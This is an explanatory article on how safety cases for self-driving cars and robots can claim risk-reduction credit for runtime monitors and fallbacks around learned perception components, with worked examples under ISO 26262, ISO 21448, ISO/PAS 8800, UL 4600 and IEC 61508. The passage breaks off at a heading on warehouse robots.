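# Runtime monitoring and fallback as credited mitigations in safety cases for learned components

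## What does it mean to credit a monitor and a fallback in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for equipment whose failure can kill people, such as nuclear shutdown systems, and makers of automated vehicles now write them too. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the observations, measurements or experiments that justify certain claims. Each step of the argument establishes a broader claim from narrower ones, leading to a single top-level claim, for example that a given car is acceptably safe on the streets of a given city.

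Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case claims because a safeguard is present. Installing a safeguard and taking credit for it are separate decisions, as in nuclear power. A plant usually has an operational control system, a limitation system that can intervene to keep the plant within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the limitation system almost certainly reduces the demands on the shutdown system, which helps because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. But the plant's safety goals rest on the shutdown system, because it is the only one for which engineers have strong enough assurance that it will work.

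The same choice arises in a self-driving car in a city. A neural network processes the camera images and outputs the positions of pedestrians. The network is a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. Its output feeds the world model, which is the car's current estimate of what is around it and how it moves, and the planning software steers and brakes based on that estimate. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the learned component or the whole car is still safe. When the monitor raises an alarm, the car carries out a fallback, which here is hard braking. In other designs, the car pulls over or switches to a simpler controller.

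*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a more elaborate design with two monitors side by side. One checks whether the driving system behaves correctly, and the other detects scenes unlike those encountered in testing. Either can trigger a safety measure, such as switching to reduced operation.

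### Why makers want the credit

Perception is hard to specify. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, cites a requirement that the car stop at a crossing when a pedestrian is crossing. From this, engineers can derive a requirement on the detector, such as locating each pedestrian to within 50 cm. They cannot refine the requirement much further, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels amount to a pedestrian. This is why makers train a network, and why they cannot check it line by line against a specification.

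Testing remains, and for rare accidents it takes a very long time. Suppose the target is one accident per 100 million km. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the standard calculation, which treats accidents as independent random events with a constant average rate. If the test allows no accident at all, the required distance is

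distance = −ln(α) / target rate,

where α is the accepted probability that a car that misses the target passes by luck. With α at 5%, the distance comes to about 300 million km. A single accident on the way fails the test, and a modified car may have to start again from zero. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, put the need at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the kind of harm. They concluded that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence before release.

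Makers of conventional safety equipment face the same statistics, but they can supplement test results with evidence from design reviews and verification. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for a given time without failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, the odds of another failure-free run of equal length are only about even. If reviews and verification have already made the engineers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, conservative Bayesian inference supports a prediction about ten times as long from the same test. That confidence comes from understanding how the system works. Engineers have little such understanding of a trained network with millions or billions of weights, so they may not be able to justify the longer prediction.

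Large fleets have since driven enough miles to show a large effect on injuries, but not enough to show a similar effect on deaths. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its human benchmark predicts for the same distance. In September, Loupia (2026) gave a newer total of 271 million miles and 841 fewer injury crashes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so average human drivers would have had about three in 271 million miles. By the formula above, showing a tenfold improvement on that rate would take about three billion miles without a fatal crash.

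Fleet mileage also becomes available late for a safety case, which has to justify putting the car on the road without a driver in the first place. A low crash rate describes the car as a whole, so it cannot by itself show how much of the safety came from a monitor rather than the learned driving software, and therefore how much credit the monitor deserves.

A monitor is appealing because the maker has less to prove about the network if it can show that a separate, simpler device catches most of the network's dangerous errors. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective: engineers trust the learned part as little as they can and rely instead on parts they know how to assure. Simon Burton, a safety engineer, takes the related view that a safety case should aim for a structured and convincing argument that the car follows safe driving principles, not an arbitrary statistic.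 With a monitor, the maker can include specific claims in that argument about what happens when the network is wrong, though whether those claims are enough depends on numbers.

### The arithmetic of credit

The basic formula is short:

accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − coverage) + rate of accidents that the fallback itself causes.

A hazardous situation here is one that would end in an accident if the monitor and fallback did nothing. Coverage is the share of those situations in which the monitor and fallback together prevent the accident.

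*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Betschinske et al., 2023) uses a scheme from ISO 21448, an automotive safety standard, in which the rate of hazardous behaviour equals the frequency of the circumstance that triggers it multiplied by the probability that the system then misbehaves. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 100 km and the camera network misses one such pedestrian in a hundred, there is one miss per 10,000 km. Some of those misses would end harmlessly because the pedestrian jumps back or the car passes in time. The standard accounts for this with further conditional probabilities for exposure, controllability and severity. The example here leaves them out and treats every miss as leading to an accident.

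Coverage is a product as well:

coverage = P(monitor detects the error) × P(detection comes in time, given detection) × P(fallback succeeds, given timely detection).

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the multiplication holds even if the factors are not independent. But engineers must measure each factor on the right population, which for the first factor means situations in which the camera network has already failed. A monitor that finds 95% of all pedestrians may find a much smaller share of those the network misses, since glare or darkness can cause both to fail.

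A short delay in the monitor can determine whether the fallback prevents a collision. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second, and on a dry road it needs roughly 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, a monitor that triggers the brakes at once prevents the collision. If the monitor first waits half a second for consistent readings, to avoid a false alarm, the car travels 7 metres before braking and needs 19 metres in total to stop. It hits the pedestrian even though the monitor detected the error and the brakes worked. Even a timely alarm can fail to help if the road is wet or if braking is the wrong response.

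If the probabilities are 0.95 for detection, 0.98 for timeliness and 0.97 for successful braking, the monitor misses 50 out of 1,000 hazardous situations. It detects another 19 too late, and in 28 more the braking fails to prevent the accident. That leaves 97 accidents and a coverage of about 0.90. With one hazardous situation per 10,000 km, the car has an accident roughly every 100,000 km. Even perfect detection would raise coverage only to 0.95, roughly halving the accident rate.

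The target was one accident per 100 million km. To reach it from one hazardous situation per 10,000 km, the monitor and fallback together may fail in only one of every 10,000 such situations, which means a coverage of 0.9999. If the three factors contribute equally to these failures, each may fail about once in 30,000 times. This assumes that the fallback never causes an accident itself.

A maker can also start from the coverage and work out how reliable the camera network must be. A coverage of 0.90 reduces risk tenfold, and a safety case may claim no more than that. The network must then produce a hazardous situation only about once in 10 million km, which is a thousand times better than in the example. By the zero-event formula, showing this takes about 30 million km of testing instead of 300 million. This reduction in testing is the practical value of the credit, but it is justified only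 if the maker has separate, sound evidence for the 0.90. Any statistical uncertainty in that figure adds to the uncertainty about the network.

*CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating the performance of learned components in operation, reports that runtime monitoring typically yields a verdict of "violated" or "not violated" and no probability of failure. Someone therefore has to convert those verdicts into a coverage figure.

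### What the fallback costs

The last term of the formula is easy to forget. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that both the checking and the remedial action add complexity and can introduce hazards. For a monitor that commands braking, the obvious hazard is a false alarm, which makes the vehicle brake hard when no intervention is needed. The driver behind may then run into it, or a standing passenger may fall.

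ISO 21448 illustrates this case with an example about emergency braking systems. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the example requires unintended braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. This comparison is deliberately strict, because most unintended braking hits nobody. But even rare collisions matter when the target is demanding. If the monitor in the running example brakes falsely once per 100,000 km, and one such event in a thousand leads to a crash, the fallback causes one accident per 100 million km. That uses up the whole allowance even if the camera network makes no mistakes.

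Making the monitor more selective is better than raising its alarm threshold, which would cause it to miss more real errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) starts from the observation that not every misperception is hazardous. If the network overlooks a pedestrian who is walking away on the far pavement, the car has no reason to brake. On this view, a good monitor intervenes only when an error matters, so it raises safety without making the car less available.

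### Where the figures hold

Every figure so far applies only to particular conditions. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions a system is designed for, and a coverage figure means little without it. At night, the network may miss pedestrians more often and the monitor may catch a smaller share of those misses. Waymo's record has similar limits. The company notes that its cities have had no significant snowfall, so its comparison with human drivers does not cover snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservation that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand.

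The figures also depend on which accidents the maker counts. An emergency brake guards against collisions ahead, but Bloomfield and Rushby point to American data that sort human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. A coverage of 0.99 for pedestrians in front of the car does not measure how well the brake protects a cyclist whom the car hits from the side while turning. A maker that credits the brake with 0.99 in a safety case has to specify which accidents the figure covers.

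### Broken parts and working parts that are not good enough

The camera system can endanger a pedestrian in two ways. The first is through a fault, such as a loose cable or a memory chip that corrupts the image. The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers the malfunctions that result from faults. The second is through a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. For example, the network may never have learned to recognise a person in a long raincoat at dusk. The raincoat and the dusk together are a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 covers this second kind of harm.

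Engineers first credited monitors with catching faults. A monitor that checks whether a camera still delivers images, or whether two processors agree on a sum, has a clear standard of correctness, and engineers can list the ways the hardware may break and test the monitor on each. They have neither such a standard nor such a list for a learned component. A car needs a network to locate pedestrians because it does not already have their correct positions, so a monitor cannot compare the network's output with them.

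The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 shows the limits of monitoring only for broken parts. An Uber test car struck her as she walked a bicycle across the road. In the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce from the investigation, the radar registered her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar, a laser scanner, 5.2 seconds before. The software then kept changing its classification of her, between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, so it never established where she was heading. The sensors were working, so a monitor that looked only for dead sensors would have found no fault. To earn credit in that situation, a monitor would have needed some way of detecting that the world model was wrong.

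## What do the automotive standards let a monitor count for?

Car makers work under several standards at once, and each credits a monitor differently. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, expresses the credit for hardware monitors as a percentage and lets makers divide a strict requirement between two parts of a design. Under ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, a monitor counts mainly through its effect on whole-vehicle tests. Newer documents on AI and automated driving require makers to argue that their safeguards work but set no scale for the result.

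### Diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 defines diagnostic coverage as the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. The standard has three bands of coverage, low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). An annex on hardware lists common mechanisms and the band each can typically reach. A parity bit, which detects some kinds of memory corruption, counts as low, while an error-correcting code can count as high.

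Suppose the memory chip that holds the camera image fails 100 times per billion hours, and any such failure could hide a pedestrian. A mechanism with 99% diagnostic coverage leaves one dangerous failure per billion hours, and a mechanism with 90% leaves ten. For ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four automotive safety integrity levels, the usual target is fewer than ten per billion hours for all failures that could violate the safety goal combined, so with 90% coverage this chip alone would reach that limit.

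Engineers can defend such a percentage because they know from handbooks and returned parts how often the chip fails and in what ways. They can also inject each kind of failure on a test bench and count how many the mechanism catches. Neither method works for a network that misses a person in a long raincoat at dusk. The chip is intact, and the network gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same image. The failure rate therefore depends on how often such scenes occur, which varies with the streets and the weather. Until someone measures that, engineers cannot defend a claim that a monitor catches 99% of the failures.

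Some researchers still apply the term "diagnostic coverage" to learned components. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) argue that their monitor for a pedestrian detector supplies the diagnostic coverage that ISO 26262 requires. The monitor checks that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres keeps a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang tested the detector in a driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. In the hard scenarios, the detector fell short of the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%).

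That would be medium coverage on the ISO 26262 scale, but with only 31 failures, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%, from the low band to the edge of the high one. The result also depends on how much rain, glare and obstruction the researchers put into the scenarios, whereas a chip's failure rate comes from operation. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

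The two missed failures are more troubling than the sample size. In both, the detector gave the pedestrian a wrong label, such as "statue", with high confidence, and the rule did not cover wrong labels. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it holds the true label of every object, but a monitor in a car on the road has no true labels and could not apply the rule as written.

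### The time between fault and harm

ISO 26262 also sets a deadline for the monitor. Detection and reaction together have to fit within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

The interval for a loose cable starts when the cable comes loose, but a network's shortcoming has been there since training, so its interval can sensibly start only when a pedestrian appears whom the network misses. The length of the interval then depends on the encounter. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, a car at 50 km/h that needs 12 metres to stop has about 1.3 seconds to detect the error and start braking. If she steps out at 15 metres, it has about 0.2 seconds. A maker that claims its monitor meets the deadline therefore has to state which encounters the deadline is based on.

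*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would make such claims checkable. For each kind of fault and each part of the operational design domain, the maker would report how long detection took, how long the fallback took to start and to reach a minimal risk condition, and where the vehicle stopped. The maker would also report the fallback's success rate with a confidence interval, and the lower end of that interval would determine the grade. The proposal distinguishes the fallback a car is designed to perform from the one it can achieve in the situation it is in. For example, a car designed to pull over may be unable to do so because the shoulder is blocked.

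One part of the proposal could credit the same fallback twice. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard by the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and its controllability, the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time. A driverless car has no such driver, so Shinde and colleagues would consider the quality of the fallback instead when rating controllability. But the standard requires engineers to grade hazards as if the vehicle had no safety mechanisms. Under the proposal, a good fallback could lower the grade of a hazard and then count again as a safety mechanism against it.

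### Splitting a requirement between the network and the monitor

An ASIL describes how rigorously engineers must specify, build and check something. QM (quality management), the grade below ASIL A, means that ordinary development practice is enough. A derived requirement normally inherits the grade of the requirement it comes from. ASIL decomposition is the exception, and it is how a monitor can lower the grade a learned component must meet.

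According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the two parts must be redundant, meaning that each can satisfy the original requirement by itself, and they must be sufficiently independent. If both conditions hold, the standard permits certain pairs of lower grades, which add up to the original grade when QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D as 1 to 4. The original grade stays in brackets, so ASIL B(D) means work at level B on a requirement that began at level D. The options for the pedestrian example are as follows.

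| Camera network and planner | Monitor and emergency brake | Rigour needed for the network |
|---|---|---|
| QM(D) | ASIL D(D) | Ordinary quality management |
| ASIL A(D) | ASIL C(D) | The lowest safety grade |
| ASIL B(D) | ASIL B(D) | The same grade as the monitor |

Decomposition reduces only the work required to guard against design errors. It doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures, such as the ten failures per billion hours above.

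The first row suits a learned component best, because even a low ASIL is hard for a network to reach. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the software methods in the standard's first edition and finds that about half of the verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, are unusable without a specification. If a specification exists but nobody can interpret the network, about three quarters of the verification methods are unusable, though nearly all the testing methods still work.

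In the driverless city car, the requirement to brake for a pedestrian in the car's path receives ASIL D because an undetected pedestrian can be killed, pedestrians are common in a city, and no driver can step in. Following the first row, the maker keeps the camera network at QM(D) and assigns ASIL D(D) to a second path, which consists of a lidar, a short conventional program that checks the lane for any solid object, and the emergency brake.

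The maker then has to show that the lidar path meets the requirement alone. If it can show this, it needs no list of the network's errors, because the lidar path brakes whether or not the network has detected a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this design a safety envelope. It works when engineers can replace a requirement that nobody can fully specify, such as recognising pedestrians, with a stricter one that they can specify, such as recognising objects. With the stricter requirement, the car may also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

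Many monitors cannot take this route because they do not satisfy the original requirement alone, as the redundancy condition demands. They check the network's output for signs of error, as Yang and Wang's does, but cannot detect a pedestrian themselves. If the network steadily reports an empty road, such a monitor may detect no error. Its value then depends on the share of the network's errors that it catches. To state that share, the maker needs a fault model that describes which errors the network makes and how often.

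Even with the lidar path, the maker needs some of that knowledge to prove that the two paths are independent. In a dependent failure analysis, engineers search for causes that could defeat both paths, such as a shared power supply, processor or software library. They can find these causes in circuit diagrams and design documents, but no document lists the reasons a network misses a pedestrian. A dark, wet coat that the camera network misses at dusk may also reflect little laser light. Engineers who do not know that the network fails on such coats have no particular reason to test the lidar on them.

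*Taming Silent Failures* also proposes a decomposition, but it is flawed. Yang and Wang pair a learned component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor built to, for example, ASIL B. Under the permitted pairs, the network must then also meet ASIL B, although they describe it as hard to verify. If the network is rated QM, the monitor has to reach ASIL D.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a vehicle can verify at runtime whether redundant subsystems are independent and diverse, and then select suitable monitoring and voting. This helps when a manufacturer adds components to a car, but someone must first work out which properties make two subsystems independent.

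### What happens after the alarm

ISO 26262 was developed around functions that a car can switch off when they fail. If lane-keeping assistance fails, the car disables it and the driver steers. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the standard tacitly assumes this is possible, but automated vehicles have to keep operating after a fault. A monitor that only disconnects the camera network leaves a moving car without perception. The maker can therefore claim credit for the monitor only in combination with a working fallback, and in the example the brake and everything that controls it must meet ASIL D as well.

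The standard's part on software offers another, looser form of credit: it recommends mechanisms for detecting and handling errors, more or less strongly depending on the safety grade (ASIL). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that in the first edition, graceful degradation is the only error-handling mechanism highly recommended for ASIL C, and that ASIL D adds independent parallel redundancy. The recommendations attach no percentage to any mechanism, so a maker can use them to justify having a monitor but not to show how much risk it removes.

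Salay and Czarnecki found that most of the detection mechanisms can work for learned components, but plausibility checks and external monitors can cover only the part of the task that engineers can specify. In one of their examples, when the detector is unsure, a simple rule treats every object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian, because pedestrians are shorter than that. The rule is cautious and easy to verify, but it helps only if the detector has noticed an object and reported low confidence.

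A monitor does not improve the quality of the network itself. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) sorts safety measures by what they assure, and it places the safety monitor among those that assure the system as a whole, not the learned component's development process or its output. A safety case can therefore cite a monitor to support a claim about the car, but not as evidence that the detector is reliable.

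The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, from 2018, and Shinde and colleagues still use its clause numbers in 2026. ISO is preparing a third edition.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, starts from scenarios where ISO 26262 starts from faults. It sorts them into four areas:

- Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous.
- Area 2 holds known hazardous scenarios.
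- Area 3 holds hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet.
- Area 4 holds unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. The scenario with the person in the raincoat at dusk begins in area 3. If a test drive reveals the problem, the scenario moves to area 2, and engineers might retrain the network, add a thermal camera or keep the car off the road at dusk. If tests then show that the change works, the scenario moves to area 1.

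Under the standard, keeping the car off the road at dusk is a functional restriction. Betschinske and colleagues list such restrictions, along with component improvements, among the modifications that the standard provides for. A restriction often needs a monitor to enforce it. For example, a rule against driving in dense fog works only if the car can detect when fog has become dense, so any safety claim based on that rule also depends on the fog detector.

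After every modification the process starts again from the changed specification, so the monitor is tested as part of the vehicle and the maker does not have to state its coverage separately. If the whole car drives the required distance without hazardous behaviour, the result already includes whatever the monitor contributed, along with the effects of its false alarms. This is a fair way to count a monitor, but it does not reduce testing, because the car still has to drive the 300 million km of the earlier example.

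An annex offers a way to reduce that distance. Betschinske and colleagues explain that if a design has redundant channels and is safe as long as one of them works, the maker may derive a separate, less strict target for each channel. In the running example, a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 100 km and the target is one accident per 100 million km, so the camera and lidar channels may both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million encounters. If their misses are independent, each channel may miss one pedestrian in 1,000. To show this for both channels with 95% confidence overall, the maker needs about 3,700 encounters without a miss by either, which takes roughly 370,000 km of driving.

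That is about 800 times less driving, but the annex permits the calculation only where the channels share no failure modes, including identical functional deficiencies. If some condition makes both channels fail in one of every 10,000 encounters, the car has a hundred times as many accidents as the target allows. Betschinske and colleagues add that the analysis needs detailed knowledge of the system's internals. They also consider a fully independent second channel usually uneconomic for a function as complex as emergency braking, so in most cases the method applies only to parts of such a function.

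It is harder for a maker to claim credit for a monitor in the unknown scenarios of area 3. A monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes could help, but a maker cannot list unknown scenarios to test it on. For this area the standard recommends real-world exploration and long-term fleet testing, and it requires monitoring in the field after release, partly to check whether the original risk estimate was accurate. It does not prescribe a statistical confidence level. Its example uses 67%, and by the zero-event formula a test at 99% would take about four times as long. Two makers can therefore report that they met the same target with very different amounts of evidence.

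### ISO/PAS 8800 and the rejected image

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues before a full standard exists. Hawkins (2025) sets out many of its requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. Makers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI components' errors and argue that the chosen combination is effective. The measures may be architectural, which would include a monitor, or may apply to how engineers develop the component. For hardware faults and conventional design errors, ISO/PAS 8800 refers makers to ISO 26262.

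Hawkins's example is a network that detects stop signs. The first safety requirement is that, when a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's path, the network correctly detects it in 95% of frames. Another requires the network to place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins turns these into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors.

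A simple monitor sits in front of the network, where a pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, or that show signs of a damaged camera. Hawkins notes that a rejection could trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle. The example does not state what share of bad images the step rejects, how often it rejects good ones or how often the safe state succeeds, and it does not relax the 95% to account for the monitor. The document illustrates only part of ISO/PAS 8800, so these omissions do not show that the specification forbids such figures.

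A figure would matter, because the same 95% of frames can lead to very different results on the road. At 50 km/h a car covers the 80 metres in just under six seconds, which gives 58 frames at an assumed ten frames per second. If the network misses two scattered frames on every approach, it meets the 95% and the car still stops each time. If it misses every frame on one approach in 20, perhaps because of low sun, and none on the others, it also meets the 95%, but the car runs one stop sign in 20. The rejection step is valuable if it catches those approaches. A safety case could claim credit for that only with data on runs of consecutive misses, which a per-frame average doesn't show. The maker would also have to decide how to count rejected frames, since leaving them out of the 95% raises the network's score without helping the car detect the sign.

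Fog may be an easier place to begin in the same example. Hawkins reports that the selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The report mentions that the vehicle could be limited to a certain level of fog. A monitor that measures haze and triggers a fallback at that limit would guard against a weakness that engineers have already measured. They could test the monitor on images just above and below the limit to get a detection rate for that one condition.

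*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, asks the maker to claim that the system monitors erroneous behaviour sufficiently and that its response is acceptable. Both claims need a justification that engineers have identified enough of the possible erroneous behaviours. As in ASIL decomposition, the credit for checking a network's output depends on knowing how the network goes wrong.

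### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucking. UL, which issues the standard, says it prescribes the topics a safety case must address but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. The topics include machine learning and the absence of a human operator who could respond to faults. The standard requires no particular technology, so a maker may use a monitor or do without one, provided it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

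The scope statement published in UL (2023) uses the word "credit" for people. It excludes credit for a human who drives or supervises the vehicle, and allows credit for training and licensing only to the degree that the qualification gives objective evidence of ability. The same rule would suit a monitor, because an ASIL certificate is evidence that the monitor was developed carefully, not of how many of the learned component's missed pedestrians it catches.

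An example about snow in the same text comes close to a full claim of credit for a fallback. The maker has excluded snow from the operational design domain, but unforecast snow may still begin during a trip. In the safety case, the maker argues that the car can stop safely in its lane despite the snow, and then argues, with evidence, that snow is so rare in that location that the added risk from occasional stops in the lane is acceptable. Makers can easily leave out this second step, which treats the stopped car as a hazard in its own right. The credit applies only to that location, so a maker that moves its fleet to a snowier city has to make the argument again.

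UL 4600 also gives monitoring a role after release. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), it requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. If a maker claims that its monitor catches 90% of missed pedestrians, an indicator could be the share of misses that engineers find only later, in recorded data. This indicator doesn't prevent accidents as they happen, but it can show that the 90% figure was too high. The paper reports no known published safety case pattern for runtime monitors, so makers had little to copy from in 2024.

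Outside review is limited too. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that conformance requires an independent assessor, who may work for the manufacturer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. The manufacturer does not have to publish any of this. It can therefore complete the whole process without anyone outside the company seeing the coverage figure it claims for a monitor.

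ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles …*, 2025) is the newest of these documents. It appeared in April 2025, replacing a technical report from 2020, and ISO marked it for revision that December. It covers level 3 systems, in which a person must take over on request, and level 4 systems, which carry out the fallback themselves. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it appeared. Its annex on AI is informative, so makers can claim conformance without following it.

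Its definitions make it harder to claim credit for monitoring a network. The fallback is the response to a relevant system failure or to leaving the operational design domain. ISO defines a failure as a deviation from intended behaviour due to a fault, and a fault as an abnormal condition. A network that overlooks a pedestrian on an ordinary street, with all its hardware intact, does not clearly meet either condition for the fallback. If a maker's monitor starts the fallback when this happens, the maker should state this in the safety case, because a reader relying on the definitions might assume that the fallback covers only broken parts and conditions outside the design domain.

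The document's approach to test driving could also make manufacturers rely more on such arguments. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft suggesting that level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current driver assistance. Citing earlier studies, they add that if makers derived the test distance for higher levels of automation as they do for driver assistance, it would be too long to be feasible. A maker that follows the draft's suggestion therefore needs other evidence to make up the difference.

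## What do the robotics and general functional-safety standards let a monitor count for?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, comes closer than the automotive documents to stating credit as a single number. It or standards built on the same ideas apply to chemical plants, industrial robots and driverless warehouse trucks. In these industries the credit normally goes to a separate, conventional safety function, such as a laser scanner that stops a robot when anything enters its path, and none goes to the learned software that steers the robot. This arrangement is fairly easy to defend as long as the safety function itself doesn't contain a trained network.

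### Risk reduction as a number

IEC 61508 distinguishes the equipment under control, such as a reactor or a robot, from the safety function that brings it to a safe state when a particular hazard threatens. Each occasion on which the safety function has to act is a demand. For functions that face a demand no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the credit is its reciprocal:

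risk reduction factor = 1 / PFD.

If a reactor would burst once in 10 years without its shutdown valve, and the valve has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, the valve reduces the risk by a factor of 200, to about one burst in 2,000 years. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. It divides each measure into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

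| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

On this scale, the coverage of 0.90 in the earlier car example corresponds to a factor of 10, at the lower edge of SIL 1. The 0.9999 that the car needed corresponds to a factor of 10,000, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

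The comparison is rough, because engineers normally calculate a PFD from hardware failures alone. For a single device whose dangerous failures show up only in a periodic test, the usual approximation is

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2,

where λ is the rate of those failures and T is the time between tests. On average a failure happens halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044 and the risk reduction factor about 230, which is in the SIL 2 band.

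This formula does not cover an intact device that fails to detect a person. IEC 61508 treats that as a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design or the way the device is built or operated. The standard requires more rigorous development at higher SILs to limit systematic failures, but does not include them in the PFD. As with an ASIL, a SIL 2 certificate therefore does not mean that a device detects at least 99 people out of 100.

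### Separation from the control system

Under IEC 61508, a maker can develop the ordinary control system as a safety-related system, meeting all the standard's requirements for one. Otherwise, the controller must be separate from the safety function and independent of it, and the maker may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, even if operating data suggest a better figure. SIL 1 begins at that limit, so a maker cannot get SIL credit for a controller without developing it to SIL requirements. IEC 61511, the process-industry version, similarly limits the credit for an ordinary control system that serves as a layer of protection to a risk reduction factor of 10.

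Under this rule, a learned controller gets no credit beyond the limit, even after years of good driving, but its maker does not have to explain how the network works. As in ASIL decomposition, the planner and the safety function must be truly independent, so they must not rely on the same camera.

### How the robot standards apply this

Most robot makers use ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. It grades them from performance level (PL) a to e, mainly by dangerous failures per hour. PL d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2. The standard also defines architecture categories, and in category 3 no single fault may disable the safety function.

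ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025, applies these grades to industrial robot arms. One of its methods lets people approach a moving arm as long as a safety function stops the arm before they can reach it. In simplified form, the distance at which the stop must begin is

distance = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + s + margin,

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time of the safety system, t_s the time the arm needs to stop and s the distance it travels while stopping. Engineers usually set v_h at 1.6 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second that stops within 0.15 metres, and a margin of 0.2 metres, the distance comes to about 1.1 metres.

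The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the robot, so the safety function does not have to predict what people will do. The arm's motion planner can work in any way, as long as a safety-rated function also keeps the arm's speed within the value in the formula.

Robots that assist or carry people cannot keep such a distance. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard and requires makers to keep the resulting risk acceptable. A maker can do this by limiting speed and force so that even a bad decision causes little harm, and here too the credit goes to the limit. Stopping is not always adequate, since some of these robots fall over when the power is cut.

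### A warehouse robot with a learned planner

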